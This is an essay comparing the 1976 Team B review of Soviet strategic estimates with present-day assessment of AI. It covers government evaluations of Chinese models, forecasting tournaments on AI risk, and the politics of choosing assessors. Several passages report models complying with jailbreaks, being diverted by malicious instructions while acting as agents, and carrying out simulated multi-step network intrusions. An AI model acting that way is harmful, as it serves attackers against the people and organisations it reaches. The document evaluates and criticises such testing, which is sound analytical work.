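Team B's best evidence was the estimators' record in the 1960s. In 1964 they predicted that the Soviets would have 400 to 700 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1970. The actual number was 1,371. Even Air Force intelligence, usually the most alarmed agency, forecast only 600 to 900 in its dissent. The estimators had assumed that Moscow would not try to match the United States, and they repeated versions of this mistake for years.

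The Intelligence Community Staff reviewed these forecasts in 1977. They found that the estimators had considered how long existing programmes had been running, how obsolete the missiles were and what else the Soviets needed to buy, but had little evidence about what would make Soviet factories stop. The staff did not blame political pressure.

The estimators had overestimated Soviet forces a few years earlier. In December 1957 they thought the Soviets might have 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but the Soviets had four. In the late 1960s, while underestimating offensive missiles, the estimators also said the Soviets might have as many as 7,000 missile-defence launchers. Treaty arrangements in 1972 and 1974 limited the Soviets to 100.

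By the time Team B met, the direction of error had changed again, from underestimates to overestimates. *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Union, 1947-1991* (Haines and Leggett 2001) includes two CIA reviews of these forecasts, from February 1976 and April 1989. Garthoff draws heavily on the later review. Every year from 1974 to 1986, the estimators expected the Soviets to modernise their strategic forces faster than they did. They overestimated the initial deployment of 10 of 17 new or modernised systems and underestimated only one.

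Admiral Anderson had attacked the 1974 estimate as too reassuring, mainly because of its confidence in American retaliation. But it overestimated the number of Soviet weapons. Podvig notes that it projected between 7,000 and 14,000 warheads on Soviet land-based missiles by the mid-1980s, while Soviet plans called for 6,200 to 6,500. Team B was right that estimates in the 1960s had been too low, but by the time it tried to correct for that mistake, the estimates had already begun to run too high.

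### The defence

The fullest defence by a member of the panel is Pipes's article *Team B* (1986), in the magazine *Commentary*. He complained that politicians and journalists had asked about the panel's motives but never whether the Soviet Union was seeking nuclear superiority. He was right that a bad motive does not make a statement false. He also pointed out that the CIA had raised its estimate of Soviet military spending from 6–8 per cent of national output to 11–13 per cent, which gave good reason to doubt its other figures.

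As Rumsfeld had told Ford, that revision made no difference to the strength of Soviet forces. It meant that they cost more, and an economy carrying such a heavy burden is more likely to slow down. Team B drew the wrong lesson, taking the larger burden as further proof that Soviet leaders put weapons before everything else.

Pipes also regarded the panel's influence as vindication. He wrote that studies under President Carter had led to the conclusion that Team B was right, and that its views were gaining influence when Ronald Reagan took office in 1981. This shows that the panel persuaded people, but it is much weaker evidence that the panel was correct, since officials in those years relied on estimates of Soviet missile accuracy that later proved too high.

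Howard Stoertz, who had managed the 1976 estimate, replied in the magazine's letters column. He agreed that later estimates were better than his own, and gave the outside panels some credit for the greater attention those estimates paid to Soviet military doctrine. But he thought Soviet behaviour since 1977 cast doubt on Pipes's claim that Moscow believed it could fight and win a nuclear war. Pipes answered that Soviet writers had toned down their boasts because the publicity about Team B had shown them that the boasts hurt their country's image. He noted that Brezhnev first called nuclear war unwinnable in January 1977, just after the story broke. The timing makes this explanation possible, but it also lets Pipes treat both the boasts and the later restraint as evidence for his claim.

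Senator Moynihan defended the panel in 1978. Haines and Leggett report that he later argued the CIA had overestimated Soviet military strength for decades and missed the decay of the Soviet economy. Former CIA officials and some scholars dispute this. His argument is also awkward for an admirer of Team B, which had thought the agency's view of Soviet power too mild.

Team B still has defenders. In 2025 the National Institute for Public Policy, a research institute, reprinted excerpts from Team B's report. In a short introduction, the editors argued that official assessments had become "divorced from reality", that the panel changed how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat, and that American analysts still make some of the same mistakes about adversaries. The last point may well be true, but the editors did not compare the panel's forecasts with what happened, and they cut the sentence in which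 Team B disclosed how the organisers had chosen its members.

### Military doctrine and political intent

A better defence relies on the political scientist Richard Betts's distinction between a doctrine for fighting a war and a political intention to start one. Generals plan to win any war they may have to fight, so their plans are much better evidence of how they would use their weapons than of whether political leaders want a war or expect to survive it. Team B could therefore be right about Soviet military doctrine and wrong about what Soviet leaders wanted or expected.

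Interviews with former Soviet officials suggest that this is roughly what happened. BDM Corporation, a Pentagon contractor, questioned senior officers, military analysts and weapons specialists around the time the Soviet Union collapsed, and finished its study in 1995. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published and summarised the results in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

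Some of the testimony supports Team B. The Soviets did seek superiority, especially in the number of intercontinental missiles, although they said this was because they believed the United States was trying to stay ahead. They also kept open the option of striking first if they saw an American attack coming. Team B described this option in 1976, and Brezhnev renounced it in 1980. BDM's analysts criticised American officials for coming to play down the danger, which could have led them to make a fatal mistake in a crisis.

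On the central question, though, the interviews contradict the panel. In 1968, nine years before the publicity that Pipes thought had changed the Soviet tone, a Soviet Defence Ministry study concluded that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. One general recalled a 1972 exercise at which Brezhnev heard that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. The general said Brezhnev trembled when asked to push a button and wanted assurance that it was only an exercise. According to the interviews, no one in the leadership believed the official ideology that the country could survive such a war.

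Former officials may misremember, and they have reasons to present themselves as cautious. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not fully persuaded by one of its main claims, that arms manufacturers rather than generals had driven the build-up. But Podvig's documents, which do not depend on anyone's memory, support the officials' account of Soviet intentions. The Soviets spent heavily on missiles that could survive an attack and on systems for launching them afterwards. They also developed a guided warhead that would have made their missiles much more accurate, and considered deploying it in the late 1970s but did not. A government set on destroying American silos in a first strike would probably have deployed it.

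Burr and Savranskaya also describe American war plans of the early 1960s, which included an option to strike first on warning of a Soviet attack. A Soviet analyst who inferred political aims from those plans, as Team B did from Soviet ones, would have concluded that Washington was preparing to start a nuclear war. Nearly all the officials BDM interviewed said they had believed this.

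## What the episode can teach about assessing AI

A sceptic could cite the Team B episode to argue that governments should discount many warnings about AI. In 1976 a group of people who already feared the Soviet Union read ambiguous evidence in the most threatening way, and many of the weapons they worried about never appeared. The sceptic would say that many people who warn about AI were also worried before most of the current evidence existed, and that they too reason about what a system might do.

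Team B's failure does not show that warnings about AI are exaggerated. The number of bombers the Soviets built has no bearing on what an AI system can do. The failure could count against AI warnings only if people generally exaggerated new dangers, but the official estimators erred in both directions, expecting far too many Soviet missiles in 1957 and far too few in 1964. Someone who remembered only the 1964 mistake could argue, just as badly, that governments always underrate new dangers.

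The comparison is more useful as a check on method. If the organisers of an assessment choose like-minded people and ask them a leading question, the group's agreement is weak evidence, whether its members are alarmed or relaxed. But AI differs importantly from Soviet intentions, because people can run an AI system and see what it does.

### Testing a rival's models

American officials now assess Chinese AI much as they once assessed Soviet missiles, but with far better access. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does this work. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download and run its models.

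NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares DeepSeek models with three models from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. In software engineering and cybersecurity, the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When evaluators used a common jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. When working as an agent, carrying out tasks on its own, the same DeepSeek model was 12 times more likely than the leading American ones to follow malicious instructions that diverted it from its task.

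Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The measurements support the narrower conclusion that a business building an agent on one of these DeepSeek models needs to protect it against hijacking. The tests covered only one Chinese company, so they could not show that foreign AI in general was dangerous. The claim that DeepSeek's models cost more to use came from comparing them with a single American model, which was 35 per cent cheaper on average for similar performance.

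The evaluators' instructions were also one-sided. President Trump's AI Action Plan required CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, and CAISI's tasks included looking for security weaknesses and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems. CAISI then reported that DeepSeek's models echoed misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did.

Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called CAISI's evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". He makes uncensored open models himself, so he has a stake in the argument. He objected that CAISI had not tested American models for American bias, and that outsiders could not reproduce results from its private benchmarks. Both are reasonable complaints. He wrongly said that CAISI had compared DeepSeek with no other open models, when one of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, was open.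 More importantly, he accepted that DeepSeek's models were easier to jailbreak, which he attributed to the company spending less on safety training, and mostly disputed how officials interpreted the results.

CAISI's next DeepSeek evaluation is a better test of whether its methods could produce a result officials would not welcome. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put this newer model about eight months behind the leading American ones, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. Some of CAISI's results show that much of the difference came from the choice of benchmarks.

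| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
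| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% (partly estimated) |

DeepSeek's model nearly matched the best American model in mathematics but fell far behind on PortBench, a benchmark that CAISI wrote and kept private. Despite Hartford's complaint, this gap is a good reason for private benchmarks, since developers cannot train a model, even by accident, on tasks they have never seen.

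To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from exam marking called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

The evaluators then find the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. On their published scale, every 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

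The eight-month figure depends partly on judgement, since CAISI chose to give five subject areas equal weight. But it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its set-up. Its tests could also favour either DeepSeek or the American models, whereas Team B had been asked only whether it could make a good case for a graver threat. CAISI reported that DeepSeek's model cost less to run than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, which reversed the 2025 finding on cost.

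CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on computers it chose, whereas analysts in 1976 could not test-fire a Soviet missile. But CAISI's comparison covers only models that companies have released. If a Chinese laboratory kept a stronger model secret, analysts would have to infer its abilities from evidence such as computer chips and budgets, and they could repeat many of the old mistakes.

### Forecasts of AI progress

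Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, so forecasts of AI depend on judgement, as Team B's did. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 on disasters that might threaten humanity. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. They made their own estimates, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another.

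The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, while the median expert on AI risk put it at 3 per cent. Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

The institute later scored the predictions that had come due, in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). One question was when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. This happened in July 2025. Superforecasters had given it a 2.3 per cent chance of happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6 per cent. Across that question and three others about AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to what happened, and the experts 24.6 per cent.

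Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, and the group less worried about extinction underestimated it by more. Team B made the opposite error. The groups' mistake looks more like the one the official estimators made in the 1960s.

Anyone whose low estimate of the risk of extinction from AI relied on slow progress now has a reason to raise it, though someone who already expected rapid progress and thought the risk was low for other reasons has much less reason to do so. Rapid progress does not show that the experts were right about extinction, because how quickly AI improves is a different question from whether people can keep control of it. Team B could likewise correctly expect many SS-20 missiles and still misjudge what Soviet leaders wanted.

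In the institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) brought together 22 people from opposite ends of the argument. The concerned participants, all experts in the subject, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. The two sides worked together to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most, an approach the organisers in 1976 did not try.

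Neither side changed its view much. The researchers expected one of the best questions they found to narrow the gap of twenty percentage points by only about one point. The two groups disagreed much less about the very long run. The sceptics put the chance that AI would have severe bad effects on humanity within a thousand years, including extinction, at 30 per cent, and the concerned group put it at 40 per cent.

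A balanced panel therefore does not guarantee agreement, or even much progress towards it. This one did show that the participants disagreed more about the coming decades than about the distant future, and that few events before 2030 would settle their disagreement. A panel of only the concerned group, or only the sceptics, would have reported a confident number and left readers unaware of both findings.

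### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Evaluators who want to know the most harm a model could do often test it without its safeguards. According to NIST (2026), developers frequently provide models to CAISI with safeguards reduced or removed. The results show what the model can do, which is only part of the risk it poses. In 1975, William Colby raised a similar objection to the idea of an outside panel.

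Cybersecurity shows how much the conditions of a test matter. In July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 also finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which would matter to an attacker but doesn't show in the average.

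The evaluators said this showed that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks if someone told it to and gave it a way in. They cautioned against concluding more because the network had no active defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately built in a route for the attack.

Such conditions would limit what even a much stronger result could show. In a hypothetical test, a model breaks into a well-protected simulated network in every attempt, although the designers had not planted a way in. But nobody was defending the network, a mistake in the set-up had given the model extra access at the start, and the evaluators had switched off its safeguards, as they did for the closed American models in July.

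With the safeguards off, the test would show what the model could do for someone who had stolen it or bypassed the safeguards, but not what an ordinary customer could get it to do. Without defenders, it could not show how often the attacks would succeed against a company whose staff might notice and respond. It also would not show whether the model could have gained the extra access by itself.

Even so, such a result would not be reassuring, because an attacker can make many attempts if each one is cheap. Suppose that real defenders would stop 97 per cent of attacks and that each attempt cost $200 (both numbers are invented for illustration). An attacker could try 100 separate companies for $20,000 and, if the attempts were independent, would have about a 95 per cent chance of breaking into at least one. In practice the attempts would not be fully independent, because companies use much of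 the same security software and a defence that stopped one attack might stop many.

Failed tests need the same care. On a benchmark of 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious kind of attack. The best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. Their success shows that the benchmark can detect this ability, so Kimi K3's failure is real evidence that it is weaker. Team B had no such check when it treated the lack of a visible Soviet submarine-detection system as grounds for suspicion. The evidence about Kimi K3 is still limited, because the evaluators could run only some of their tests on it and an attacker with more time or better tools might get further.

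### Who chooses the assessors

Direct tests leave less room for the assessors' opinions, but somebody still decides who does the testing, what they look for and which results the public sees. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns as director of CAISI after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that observers attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of his former employer, Anthropic. The article also says that in June the administration stopped the office from publishing its assessments of models.

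Senator Ted Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*, asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing where possible. He noted that an executive order of 2 June had set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The head of the National Security Agency would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Officials have a good reason for some of this secrecy, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help attackers. But outsiders cannot correct an assessment they have not seen, and in 1976 they had to rely on leaks.

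The office has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. In November, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that this would lead to altered or muted findings, while others thought it might bring the centre more attention and money.

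A new reporting line creates the conditions for what Joshua Rovner calls indirect politicization, though it is not evidence that anyone has changed a result. People who saw a director lose his job after four days may change results without an explicit order.

The centre has continued to publish some model assessments, despite the claim that it stopped. NIST's list of the centre's updates includes three after June, of the Chinese models GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. All three assessments may be accurate. NIST (2026) even wrote that GLM-5.2 appeared "potentially more robust" against hijacking and jailbreaks than other Chinese open models. But if the centre publishes its tests of foreign models and keeps its tests of American ones secret, the public will learn much more about the faults of foreign models.

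Company involvement in AI assessment creates a conflict of interest that the Soviet estimates did not have to the same degree. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) complains that claims about AI safety still rely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select. A developer has reasons to exaggerate what its model can do, since this attracts customers and investors, and to play down the danger, since this helps it avoid delays and regulation. Together, these motives can produce an assessment that overstates the model's useful abilities and understates the danger of its harmful ones.

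A company can get this result even with honest assessors if it gives them a narrow task. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) that red teaming began as a way of challenging a plan's basic assumptions, but that AI companies mostly use it to look for flaws in a model they have already built. Such a team may find many faults and fix them all without asking whether the company should have built the system, or what will happen when people combine it with other software. A reader would learn little about those larger risks from the team's clean report.

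The same goes for a government panel. If a President asked a group of AI optimists to make a good case that warnings about AI were overblown, they almost certainly could, because the evidence about future systems is thin enough to support several conclusions. Their report would be the mirror image of Team B's. The Senate committee's objection to one-sided panels would apply equally to this panel and to one whose members all expect disaster.

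Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that the AI industry and AI safety organisations have both gained too much control over these judgements. In their view, claims about a race with China and "speculative" existential risks have let technologists decide how much danger the public should accept. They contrast this with the approach of Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy experts should measure a risk and society should decide how much of it to tolerate. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people.

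Their point about who should set the limits is strong, and it would have helped in 1976, when Team B both described the Soviet threat and argued that its critics were complacent about it. Their doubts about what AI can do are weaker. They write of "unverifiable and unsubstantiated claims regarding AI capabilities", but evaluators have since measured some of the most worrying cyber capabilities directly. Calling a risk speculative also does not show that it is small. Starr's method works best when engineers can estimate how often something fails, and nobody can yet estimate that for a kind of AI that does not exist.

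The hardest questions are about what AI systems will try to do. A test can show whether a model can break into a network, much as the technical panels could argue about a missile's accuracy. It is much harder to show whether a more capable system would reliably follow its operators' intentions when it had a chance not to. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that there is little scientific consensus on how hard this problem is, and quotes Anthropic's view that it could be anything from very easy to impossible.

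She proposes that any government project to build such systems should have a team that estimates the risks, separate from the people who manage them. Technical staff would also have a formal way to dissent anonymously, with someone else presenting their case. This would protect the assessors from people with an interest in pressing ahead, but not from their own shared assumptions. A team made up entirely of people who think the problem is easy, or entirely of people who think it is hopeless, would give a predictable answer even if it were independent of the project's managers.
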